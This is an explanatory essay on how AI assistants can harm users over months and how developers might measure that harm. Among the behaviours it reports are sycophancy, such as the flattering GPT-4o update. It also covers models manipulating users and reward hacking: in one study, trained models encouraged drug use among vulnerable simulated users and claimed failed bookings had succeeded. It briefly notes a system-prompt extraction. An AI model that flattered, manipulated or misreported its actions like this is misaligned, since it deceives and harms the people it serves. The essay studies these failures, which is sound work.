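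Developers can catch more failures by scoring the whole conversation instead of only the last reply. In one ImpactBench conversation, a simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra to help weigh a dull but stable job against a promising one in another city. The model first suggested a sensible way to compare them, but when the user got frustrated, it told them to turn the offer down. When the user questioned this, the model admitted it had sounded too certain and returned to discussing the trade-offs. Its final reply looked fine, but a judge that read the whole conversation caught the moment when the model took over the decision.

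But Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that even their longer, six-turn tests can't represent slow processes such as dependence and skill erosion. Outside experts also thought the example conversations tested the intended behaviour adequately in only 20 of 33 assessments, and were unsure in ten.

### Do the warning signs predict harm?

Neither benchmark settles this question. Huang and colleagues say that they measure precursors of harm and that measuring the harm itself would require observing users over time. They chose the precursors by consulting more than 30 psychologists, drawing on a few lawsuits over severe harm to young users, and reviewing research on human relationships. That research links flattery, agreement and self-disclosure to liking and attachment.

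The randomised trial by Kirk and colleagues supports the link to attachment, but not a link to worse emotional or social health. Because attachment peaked at moderate warmth, making a very warm model somewhat less warm could increase attachment.

Good behaviour by an assistant doesn't guarantee low dependence either. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, users of the version of ChatGPT that most encouraged human contact were slightly more dependent than users of the other versions.

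Training against these warning signs is still a sensible precaution. It has little downside, since few people want an assistant that disparages their friends. But nobody has yet shown that these behaviours predict harm. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to models that differ only in the warning signs and follow them long enough to see a difference.

Some slow harm has no warning sign. When a user asks an assistant for a recipe instead of calling a relative, or a pupil gets a correct solution to every problem from it, the replies may contain nothing for training to correct.

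### Rewarding outcomes that arrive months later

The alternative is to train on what happens to users. Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode optimised for users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply. Users would choose whether the assistant does a task, thinks it through with them or challenges them, and they could overrule it when it disagreed.

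Of the three kinds of training signal the paper describes, the one that takes the fewest resources scores single replies for habits that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone live with uncertainty. This is much like training against warning signs, and it also needs evidence that the habits matter. The one that takes the most resources requires following users over time and favouring conversations that led to less regret or greater clarity.

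A middle option is to use a model that predicts, partway through, how things will turn out. Suppose it rates a user's prospects at 6.0 out of 10 before a session and 6.2 afterwards. The developer can use the difference, 0.2, as the reward for that session without waiting months. When the rewards are added up over many sessions, the intermediate ratings cancel out, so the total depends only on the first and last ratings. This is a simple form of potential-based shaping. It spreads a distant reward over many earlier steps, but as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't help anyone decide what the reward should be. Somebody must also collect real outcomes to train the predictor.

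Long-term outcomes contain very little information about individual replies. Suppose a warmer style lowers users' well-being by 0.1 standard deviations over 200 sessions. An experiment with about 1,600 people per version would have an 80% chance of detecting this. If every session contributes equally, one session's share is 0.0005 standard deviations, and an experiment would need about 63 million people per group to have the same chance of detecting it. Training can pool similar replies from many users, which helps a lot, but it is still far easier for a developer to find out which version is better for people than to work out which reply to change.

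Researchers have more control in simulations. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026), models run a simulated business where decisions can help or hurt the business much later. The researchers can return the business to the same morning and let a model continue from there four times with the same random events, so any difference in the results comes from what the model did. This method can still fail when success is rare. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, all four fail about 81% of the time, and training has no successful attempt to compare with the failures.

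Nobody can rerun the same month of a user's life to compare how different assistant responses turn out. A company has only one history per person, and that history includes break-ups, new jobs and holidays that had nothing to do with the assistant.

Models also change faster than long-term outcomes appear. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. A six-month follow-up that began when GPT-5.5 was released would have ended after GPT-6 Astra came out, so its findings would apply to the newer model only if the two affected people in similar ways.

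Anderson and colleagues also take objections of principle seriously. Long-term tracking threatens privacy, and a company that optimises for well-being has to decide what well-being is. They answer both objections by requiring consent. Users would opt in, share as little as possible and be free to leave. This makes the proposal much easier to defend, but it also limits what it can achieve, because the people who most need an assistant that disagrees with them may be the least likely to opt in. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people try three versions of an assistant, more than half chose the sycophantic one.

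### Changing the user instead of helping them

Even perfect outcome data would leave a deeper problem, because an assistant can raise its score by changing what the user wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out the mathematics. They make the reward depend on θ, which stands for everything about a person that affects their judgement, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. If R(a, θ) is how a person in state θ rates action a, a system that tries to please the user at every step maximises

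R(a₁, θ₁) + R(a₂, θ₂) + … + R(aₙ, θₙ).

Ordinary training treats θ as fixed. Here, the system's actions can change it.

In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first time a system shows him one, he rates it at −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, who rates each later one at +100. The system's total reward is zero after two steps and positive after three, so if it plans at least three steps ahead, its best strategy is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple case in which a person can change once and never change back. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

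Rewarding only short-term results can still encourage manipulation, because some manipulation works immediately. Clickbait gets clicks today but loses readers' trust later, so only a system scored on later results has a reason to avoid it. Training on long-term outcomes could therefore discourage flattery that users come to resent, but it could also encourage slow persuasion that they come to endorse.

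The difficulty is deciding whose judgement counts once the person has changed. Carroll and colleagues compare eight options and find a flaw in each.

| What the system tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user's judgement at each moment | It pays to change the user early and collect higher ratings later |
| The user's judgement at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so almost any influence is acceptable |
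| The user's judgement at the start | The user can't change their mind, and may end up miserable pursuing an old goal |
| The judgements the user would have had without the AI | The AI can't help them improve on those judgements, and may still influence them badly |
| The user's judgement at each moment, without altering how they would have developed | Often only doing nothing qualifies |
| The user's judgement of the next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
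| One set of judgements chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the user for the worse |
| Every possible version of the user, all of whom must be at least as satisfied as without the AI | There may be no such option except doing nothing |

Standard training on human preferences also has this problem. Carroll and colleagues compare it to the second row, since people judge a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

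People go to teachers and therapists to change, so doing nothing isn't ideal either. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI systems can find acceptable compromises, since people manage to help one another without a theory of whose judgement counts. That's fair, but training an AI system can involve testing millions of replies to find out which ones raise a score, and friends don't learn to help each other that way.

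This matters for the outcomes Anderson and colleagues have in mind, which include reduced regret. An assistant could reduce regret by helping someone make a better decision, or by persuading them that a bad one was fine. If the target were lower loneliness on a questionnaire, it could encourage the user to see more people or convince them that they don't need anyone, and both could produce the same score. A maths exam taken without the assistant is much harder to manipulate, so training on long-term outcomes looks safer for skill than for emotional life.

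### What models learned from simulated users

Experiments have shown that models can learn shortcuts like these in training, though only within short conversations. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. The model had already had safety training, and at first it behaved well in nearly every test. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging simulated users to act on urges such as drug use when they rewarded it for doing so. In another test, a booking tool failed without the user seeing, and the model learned to say that the booking had gone through.

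In the therapy conversations, the researchers then made only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave bad advice almost only to them. An assistant needs the same ability to tell users apart to protect someone with an eating disorder, but here the training rewarded the model for using it to exploit the 2%.

The obvious fixes worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour. The model did score better on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so its developers would have had more confidence in it with little justification. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead nudged users to give up on their bookings. These results are a good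 reason not to treat falling violation rates on any benchmark as proof that harm is falling.

Williams and colleagues used simulated users and models that are now very old, though they found similar behaviour in a larger, 27-billion-parameter model. In their main experiments, they rewarded the model over only one or two turns. When they tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and the model didn't become significantly more harmful. They expect manipulation to become more effective as long-term training methods improve, but they didn't demonstrate this. Soon afterwards, training on real users' ratings also caused trouble. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and its training had included thumbs-up data.

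*Long-term Measurements* (2026) suggests detecting signs of harm, such as deskilling, in users' messages and using them in training as either rewards or firm limits. Limits seem safer, because a model gains nothing by pushing a measurement further once it's within bounds, whereas a reward always favours pushing further. Either way, the model could still learn to influence the messages, for example by steering users away from topics that would reveal the skills they have lost.

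*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to write only the code that another model finds highly predictable and to leave the important design decisions to the person. This method doesn't measure outcomes, and because the reward includes no survey or rating, the assistant has no answers to manipulate. But a beginner may need to practise writing the same code that a model finds predictable, so the method could preserve an expert's control and still stop a novice from learning.

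### Measuring outcomes without training on them

Anderson and colleagues suggest first using follow-ups with volunteers to evaluate models, and training on them only where researchers have validated them. For self-reported outcomes such as loneliness and regret, there is a good case for using follow-ups only for evaluation. Once a company trains a model to raise a survey score, a higher score no longer shows whether users are better off or have just learned to answer differently.

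A company that uses the survey to choose between two finished versions of a model is also selecting for high scores, so it could still pick the more manipulative one. But choosing once between two versions gives manipulation far fewer chances to emerge than training that adjusts a model over thousands of conversations. It also requires much less data, because the company only has to learn which version leaves people better off, not which replies caused the difference.

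## How can commercial metrics make an assistant seek approval?

A company that picks its models by how many users come back does so again with every update, often choosing among many candidates. If people are even slightly more likely to return to a flattering version, the assistant can become more flattering with each release, even if no reward model ever gave flattery a higher score.

The same thing happens in plant breeding. A farmer who sows seed only from the tallest plants gets taller plants. If tall plants tend to need more water, the new plants will need more water too, even though the farmer didn't want that.

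This can only happen if candidates for an update differ in how readily they please people. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 13 saved versions of open models from five families. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, already deferred to claims in the prompt, but they rarely dropped an answer just because the user objected. Every model with further training did drop answers for that reason. Candidates usually differ in that further training, so they could easily differ in how readily they give in.

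### The arithmetic of picking a winner

Suppose a company tests ten candidates and releases the one with the highest return rate. Measure return rate and flattery in standard deviations from the average candidate, assume that both follow a bell curve, and call the correlation between them ρ. A candidate that is R standard deviations above average on return rate will then be ρR above average on flattery, give or take some luck. The best of ten on return rate averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.5, the winner's average flattery is therefore

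0.5 × 1.54 = 0.77

standard deviations above the mean. A model at that level is more flattering than about 78% of candidates.

The correlation of 0.5 is invented. The table gives the winner's extra flattery for other correlations and other numbers of candidates.

| Candidates tested | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
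| 10 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

In any single release, even with ten candidates and a correlation of 0.5 between flattery and the commercial metric, the candidate that scores best on the metric is less flattering than average about one time in five.

Measuring return rates more accurately makes the problem worse. If half of the variation in measured return rates is noise, the correlation between flattery and the measured rate falls from 0.5 to 0.35, and the winning model is only 0.54 standard deviations more flattering than average. A company that runs a larger A/B test to remove the noise will select better for return rate, but it will also get a more flattering model.

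Now suppose each new set of ten candidates is spread around the last winner in the same way, with the same correlation. Each release then adds another 0.77 standard deviations on average, for a total of 3.85 after five releases. By then, only about 3 in 100 companies would have a model no more flattering than the average candidate they started with.

That is close to a worst case, because it assumes that each new set of candidates inherits all of the last winner's flattery. If they inherit only half, the winner's flattery levels off at 1.54 standard deviations above the starting point. The correlation may also shrink as models become more flattering, since people can get tired of praise. A standard deviation here is the typical difference between one company's candidates, so if the candidates are nearly identical, even 3.85 standard deviations might be too little for a user to notice.

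People also return to an assistant because it's useful. If usefulness has the same 0.5 correlation with return rate and is unrelated to flattery, the winner will on average be 0.77 standard deviations more useful as well. The company now has a more useful product that also flatters people more, and the return rate doesn't show whether usefulness or flattery brought them back. Going back to the older version would also lose the added usefulness.

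### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, followed much of this pattern. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed it for The New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, using interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that by April 2025, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success at OpenAI.

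For that month's update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes. They gave the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety to some users in A/B tests. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

HH still had to go through what OpenAI calls a vibe check, in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it comes across. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that HH felt off to the team. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

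OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is milder. It says that some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but that sycophancy didn't come up explicitly in hands-on testing, where some were more concerned about tone and style. In both accounts, staff had doubts before the launch. The accounts differ on how clearly anyone had identified the problem, and so on whether OpenAI overruled a specific warning or only a vague unease.

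OpenAI's launch process included no formal test for sycophancy that could have settled the question, although Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had to weigh good test scores and A/B results against its testers' impressions, and it launched HH because users who had tried it liked it.

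The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users quickly complained that ChatGPT was praising them too much. When one asked, as a joke, about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. More worryingly, Fortune described a screenshot in which a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and GPT-4o called this "incredibly powerful".

By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the original prompt, which included an instruction to match the user's "vibe". If that's accurate, part of the flattery came from an instruction that OpenAI could change without retraining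 the model.

The rollback restored GG, a version from late March that also had a flattery problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. But GG was better than its predecessors at maths, science and coding, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains, so GG again became the version that most people used.

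### The reward and the launch decision

Training was part of the cause. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. A few days earlier, OpenAI had written in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

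OpenAI trained on users' choices between responses as well as on their ratings. According to a blogger's extracts from a Wall Street Journal article, *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, ChatGPT showed people pairs of responses millions of times a day and asked which they preferred. Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on this feedback didn't do much better on internal tests of science or reasoning. But users liked the model, so engineers kept training updates this way, although some staff had warned that overusing the feedback could make the model unsafe.

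The launch decision was a separate cause. The programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting test scores and A/B results overrule the testers (Willison, 2025). If OpenAI had sided with the testers, it would not have released HH, regardless of the rewards used to train it. With the right rewards but the same launch rule, OpenAI would still have released the candidate that people liked and returned to most, along with any flattery that made them prefer it.

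The two causes also overlapped. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among its A/B test metrics, so the same kind of feedback helped train the model and then evaluate it. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well in a test that counts them, so that test can't reveal that the training went too far.

All this makes the episode poor evidence for the effect of selection alone. Training also pushed the model toward flattery, and OpenAI hasn't published how flattering the losing candidates were. If they were all as flattering as HH, picking a different one would have changed little. The episode does show that good user metrics led OpenAI to release a model despite the doubts of the staff whose job was to judge its tone.

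It also took public complaints to reverse the decision. HH was so flattering that people mocked it within days. GG's flattery was milder and didn't provoke the same outcry, and it remained.

### Fifteen versions at Meta

Meta has described choosing models by engagement in far more detail. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company developed 15 successive versions of the model behind its AI characters, which people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to increase engagement, which is a more natural goal for a social product than for a general assistant, but a company could build an assistant the same way.

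Return visits can't directly serve as a training reward, because no formula links the words of a reply to whether someone comes back. The team instead trained a reward model to approximate engagement, using annotators' judgments of which of two replies was more engaging. They trained other reward models on real users' behaviour, such as whether they continued a conversation within ten minutes. The team used the reward models' scores to train a new chat model, then compared it with the current one in an A/B test, typically giving each to 10% of users for seven days.

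The researchers report engagement breadth, which reflects how regularly people use the product, and engagement depth, which reflects how much they use it, counting only those who do. Seven of the eight versions Meta deployed after the public launch in July 2024 raised both measures. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Version 12 was the exception. The reward model rated its replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, well above the usual 50–65%. Yet engagement breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The chat model had learned to write replies that scored well with the reward model but didn't please people. Afterwards, the team treated a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning sign, and engagement began to rise again.

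This is good engineering, because the A/B test showed the team when its reward model had stopped predicting engagement. But a company would have to measure something besides engagement to find out when engagement has stopped tracking what's good for users.

Nie and colleagues found that users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and pleasantries are common. A model trained to earn that rating would learn to flatter, as ChatGPT had. Because of this risk, they did not use such signals directly as a reward in reinforcement learning, only to help pick good replies as training examples. This reduces the problem within training, but Meta still judged each finished version by how much people used it.

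Meta chose between training methods in the same way. The team trained two models from the same starting point and on the same data, but with different reinforcement learning algorithms, and Meta adopted the algorithm whose model got 1.52% more breadth. If one algorithm also happened to produce more flattery, a company could adopt it without anyone having checked for flattery.

Over the 15 versions of Meta's characters, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. One would expect these changes if selection favoured pleasing people, but they could also mean that the characters became better company. The paper's response metrics don't include sycophancy, so we can't tell from the results whether the characters became more flattering.

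A smaller experiment shows that a habit can spread even when the reward model can't reward it. The team removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, but the average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of training, because the chat model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Flattery might pass from one version to the next in a similar way, since Meta trains new versions on conversations with older ones, but the experiment tested only emojis.

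### Predicting return visits before anyone tries the model

A week-long A/B test limits how many candidates a company can compare. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Meta uses to predict these tests' results for a general, tool-using assistant.

The tool uses a classifier trained on past conversations to predict whether a user would start a new session within six hours. Each candidate model answers the same 4,832 prompts from real conversations. The classifier scores the answers, and the team compares the candidate's average with the current model's. A formula then predicts the effect on engagement over a week from this difference and a few other facts, including whether the candidate belongs to a more capable class of model.

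The researchers finalized the formula, then checked it against 113 comparisons from eight later A/B tests. It confidently predicted a change in 75 comparisons, and the A/B tests found a significant change in the predicted direction in 58 of those. It missed ten of the 68 significant changes but never predicted one in the wrong direction. Its F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, was 81.1%. Using the classifier's score alone gave an F1 of 34.3% and the wrong direction 31 times.

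Most of that advantage came from comparisons between models of different capability. When two models were in the same class, the full formula scored 66.7% and the classifier alone 63.0%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Same-class comparisons are more relevant to flattery because Meta uses the tool mainly to choose between similar candidates, either checkpoints (copies of one model saved at different points in training) or different system prompts.

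A company can write twenty system prompts for one unchanged model and keep those that seem likely to bring people back. If the prompts it keeps also make the assistant more flattering, the company has made it seek approval without any training. Retraining the model would change neither the prompts nor how the company chose them.

Because a prediction takes few resources, a company can also consider more candidates. In the invented example, going from 10 candidates to 100 raises the winner's extra flattery from 0.77 to 1.25 standard deviations. The real increase would be smaller, because a prediction tracks return visits less closely than an A/B test does.

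The paper acknowledges that the tool's target is not user welfare, that tuning a system for engagement can reward needlessly long interactions, and that a return within six hours doesn't show that the assistant was useful. It says Meta should use the predictions only to decide which candidates get an A/B test, and should base launches on experiments and human review. This is a reasonable safeguard, but the predictions still affect launches, because a candidate that never gets a test is unlikely to be launched. The tests themselves also measure engagement, so only the human reviewers can give weight to anything else.

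### Do people return for flattery or for help?

The argument so far depends on people returning more often to flattering assistants. Ibrahim and colleagues found a preference for sycophancy, but other experiments haven't.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with someone else. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to an ordinary assistant, talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic, or decided without AI. The ordinary assistant was already 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the person's leaning. For the more sycophantic one, the difference was 59 points.

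People found the more sycophantic assistant less useful and less enjoyable. There was also weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again for a later decision. That measure is the closest to a return rate, and the result suggests that more flattery does not bring more people back, contrary to the usual assumption. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a study of everyday tasks, similarly found that neither of two extra-sycophantic assistants got significantly better ratings than the ordinary one.

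Conlon and Schwardmann suggest one explanation, that today's models are already about as validating as people want. If so, the correlation between flattery and return visits would be positive for a blunt model, close to zero for a typical one and negative for a model like HH. Selection would then raise flattery only to the level people like best, so it wouldn't keep climbing as it does in the invented example.

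Conlon and Schwardmann sent their participants' standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy in newer ones. If every release had added a noticeable amount of flattery, a trend should have appeared. However, the test covered only first replies about economic decisions, and people may want more validation when talking about a break-up. Companies may also have been working against sycophancy, especially after April 2025, which would hide any upward pressure from selection.

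Even if flattery stops increasing, it does so at the level that brings the most people back, which isn't necessarily the level that's best for them. The current level did no obvious damage to the decisions in this experiment. Talking to the ordinary assistant moved people away from their initial leanings by an average of 0.22 standard deviations, apparently because it gave them new information as well as encouragement. Most of this effect disappeared with the more sycophantic version, but that version didn't push people further towards their leanings than having no assistant did.

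An average can also hide a small group of devoted users. Fortune (2026) reported that before OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, possibly about 100,000 people, still used it every day. Some of them said they didn't feel the same connection with newer models. A company that counts return visits would count each of these people as a success every day, whether or not the model was helping them.

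Many people return to an assistant because it is useful. OpenAI told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it looks at return visits for this reason. Meta's results support this. Letting its characters draw pictures on request raised breadth by 1.7%, a gain that is hard to attribute to flattery. In the first batch of A/B tests for the prediction tool, knowing which of two models was more capable was nearly enough to predict how engagement would change. The paper doesn't include the formula's weights, but the most likely reason is that people return more to better models.

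A higher return rate is some evidence that a model has improved, and a company that ignored it would lose useful information. But good and bad answers can both bring users back. Someone may return the next evening for another recipe because the first was good, or within the hour because the instructions for a tax form were wrong. Someone whose problem is completely solved may not return for a month.

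### Is this just a badly specified reward?

A sceptic could argue that this is still a training problem. Picking the best of ten models is a crude form of optimisation with return rate as the reward. If that reward is wrong, the company should correct it as it would any other.

This is mathematically right, but in practice it matters where the wrong reward is, because retraining doesn't change the rule for choosing between candidates. Suppose retraining makes every candidate one standard deviation less flattering. If each release adds back 0.77 standard deviations of flattery, the improvement is gone by the second release. The company would have to repeat the correction every time, and it would first have to notice that flattery was returning.

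Training can still help, because choosing the most popular of ten candidates adds flattery only if the candidates differ in how much they flatter. If training halved those differences, the winner's extra flattery would fall from 0.77 to about 0.21 standard deviations, measured on the original scale. It falls by more than half because smaller differences in flattery also have less influence on whether users return. A strong reward against sycophancy is therefore worth having, even in a company that chooses its models by return rate.

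The company can also change the rule, for example by rejecting any candidate that fails a sycophancy test before it looks at the A/B results. If the test allows each version to be up to 0.2 standard deviations more flattering than the last, flattery can rise by two standard deviations over ten releases. A fixed limit on flattery would stop the rise. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to include sycophancy tests in its launch process, which changes how it chooses models as much as how it trains them.

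A test can only limit the kinds of flattery it measures, and the most popular model that passes may flatter people in some other way. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, the two extra-sycophantic assistants validated users at almost identical rates on ELEPHANT, a benchmark for sycophancy in personal advice. But one of them was more likely to accept the user's framing of a problem and to tell both sides of a moral conflict that they were right. A company that measured only validation would have judged the two equally safe.

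A test for sycophancy can also reject good behaviour. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) examined responses to people seeking moral advice. Responses that counted as more socially sycophantic were also more receptive, meaning that they engaged with other people's views in a way that makes disagreements go better. A company that penalised every sign of warmth could make its assistant colder but no more honest, and people might have good reason to stop using it.

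Whatever test a company adopts, someone there has to be willing to reject a popular model that fails it. Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* that in December 2025 Altman was asking staff to make "better use of user signals" and to get OpenAI to the top of LM Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by which answers users prefer.

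## How could anyone measure what an assistant does to its users over months?

A company can't reject a popular model for harming people unless it knows about the harm, and it can't learn that from how often users return. It needs longitudinal monitoring, which means measuring the same users repeatedly over weeks or months to see how they fare.

The most reliable method is to randomly assign users to different versions of an assistant and check months later whether one group is doing worse. This is feasible for harm that shows up in the average user, but only the largest AI companies have enough users to detect harm to one in a thousand.

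### How many people a study needs

Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists. They also usually accept a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. To detect a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

people. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. A difference of 0.10 standard deviations, which is about how much loneliness fell when people gave up AI for two weeks, takes about 1,570 people per group.

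Surveying the same people repeatedly lowers the number of participants a study needs, because researchers can subtract differences between people that existed before the study. Suppose a person's scores on any two surveys have a correlation of 0.7. Adjusting for one survey at the start reduces the number needed to about 800 people per group. Also averaging four later surveys reduces it to about 450.

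Rare outcomes need far more people. If a share p of one group and a share q of the other have the outcome, each group needs about

7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

people.

| Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.10 standard deviations | 1,570 |
| 0.05 standard deviations | 6,280 |
| 0.02 standard deviations, as when 2% of users get worse by a full standard deviation | 39,200 |
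| A rare outcome doubling from 0.15% to 0.30% | 15,700 |
| A rare outcome rising from 0.15% to 0.18% | 287,000 |

The two groups in the last row need 574,000 people in total, more than a university team could realistically recruit. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so OpenAI could have filled both groups with less than 0.1% of them.

The last row also assumes that cases are identified without error. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users. Nearly half of its flags would be false, and each group would need to grow to about 632,000 people.

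### Keeping some users on an older version

A holdout group is a random sample of users whom a company keeps on an older version, or without a new feature, after updating everyone else.

Google used long experiments to decide how many ads to show. In a short test, more ads bring in more money, but the extra ads are worse, and people gradually learn to ignore ads. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) call this ads blindness in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. The research paper behind that article, Hohnhold and O'Brien's *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), warns that a short-term effect doesn't always predict what happens once users have changed their behaviour. According to a 2022 blog post with the same title, Google found that fewer ads earned it more in the long run, and it cut advertising on mobile devices by 50%.

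Researchers can test whether a product has changed users' habits by giving two groups different versions, then switching both groups to the same one. If people who used to see more ads still click less when both groups see identical ads, they have learned to ignore them. A company could run the same test with a warm assistant and a cooler one. If people who had the warm one for six months still confide less in friends than the other group does after both switch to the same model, the warm assistant has changed their habits.

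Most product changes don't need such a long test. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, most of whom agreed that short-run and long-run effects usually go in the same direction. In 200 tests at Netflix, for example, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

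The exceptions often involve the quality of content. Facebook stopped using some of its quality signals, including one against clickbait, when ranking posts for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a holdout group. Flattery, like clickbait, may have an immediate appeal that wears off, so an assistant's tone is worth testing over a long period.

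However, Facebook and YouTube measured activity, and by that measure dependence on an assistant would look like a success even after two years. A holdout for an assistant also has to measure well-being or skill. Collis describes a similar study in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, a nine-year experiment at Facebook that used a holdout group who saw no ads to study users' welfare.

Holdouts are harder to run for assistants. Users who stay on an old model miss safety fixes, so it's usually better to hold back one feature or a change of tone than a whole model. Many people also use several assistants. If people in both groups do half their chatting with other assistants, a true difference of 0.10 standard deviations might shrink to 0.05, which would quadruple the number of people needed to detect it.

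Companies can also run a holdout for years and learn nothing. *SQR* (2018), a guide to online experiments, warns that this usually happens and recommends long holdouts only when the company has a clear question to answer.

### Taking the assistant away

A holdout can't reveal harm that both versions cause equally. To detect such harm, researchers need some people to go without any assistant, as in the trial by Zhao and colleagues.

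But stopping doesn't always reverse the effects of starting. A programmer who has lost a skill over a year won't recover it in a two-week break, so a deactivation experiment could make the assistant look harmless. It could also make the assistant look more helpful than it is, if people feel worse for a few days because they have lost a habit.

Researchers could instead offer a free subscription to randomly chosen people, then compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't. Nobody has to give anything up, but many people will ignore the offer. If only one person in five uses AI more because of it, an effect of 0.10 standard deviations on those people becomes 0.02 across the whole group, and the study needs 39,200 people per group instead of 1,570.

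### Surveying the same people again

Surveys can cover what logs leave out, such as whether someone has stopped seeing friends. They are more useful when researchers can link the answers to how people use the product. Phang and colleagues linked answers from a pop-up survey on ChatGPT's website to respondents' conversations. People who said they considered ChatGPT a friend also expressed more affection and sought more support in their conversations.

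The survey got 4,076 responses, but the researchers could compare answers with conversations for only about 400 people, partly because they excluded anyone who didn't chat mostly in English. The survey also appeared only on the web, while the voice mode they were studying was at first available only on phones. So even a company with hundreds of millions of users can end up with a small and unusual sample.

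Regression to the mean is a less obvious problem with following people over time. In the month-long trial that Phang and colleagues describe, people who had little social contact at the start tended to gain some, while people who had a lot tended to lose some. This may have happened because an extreme score is partly luck, so the next score is usually closer to average.

Suppose a company surveys users whose loneliness is two standard deviations above average, and scores on successive surveys have a correlation of 0.7. On the next survey, these users will average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, even if the assistant has no effect on them. That apparent improvement of 0.6 standard deviations is six times the effect that Zhao and colleagues measured. The company would need a randomised comparison group to avoid attributing it to the assistant.

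A study can underestimate harm when harmed users are more likely than others to stop answering. Suppose a version makes 10% of its users worse off by a full standard deviation, for an average effect of 0.10 standard deviations. If half of the harmed users leave the study but only a fifth of the others do, harmed users will make up 6.5% of those who remain, and the measured effect will drop to 0.065. Surveys inside the product are especially prone to this problem because they can't reach anyone who has quit. Researchers should contact those people by email and pay them to respond.

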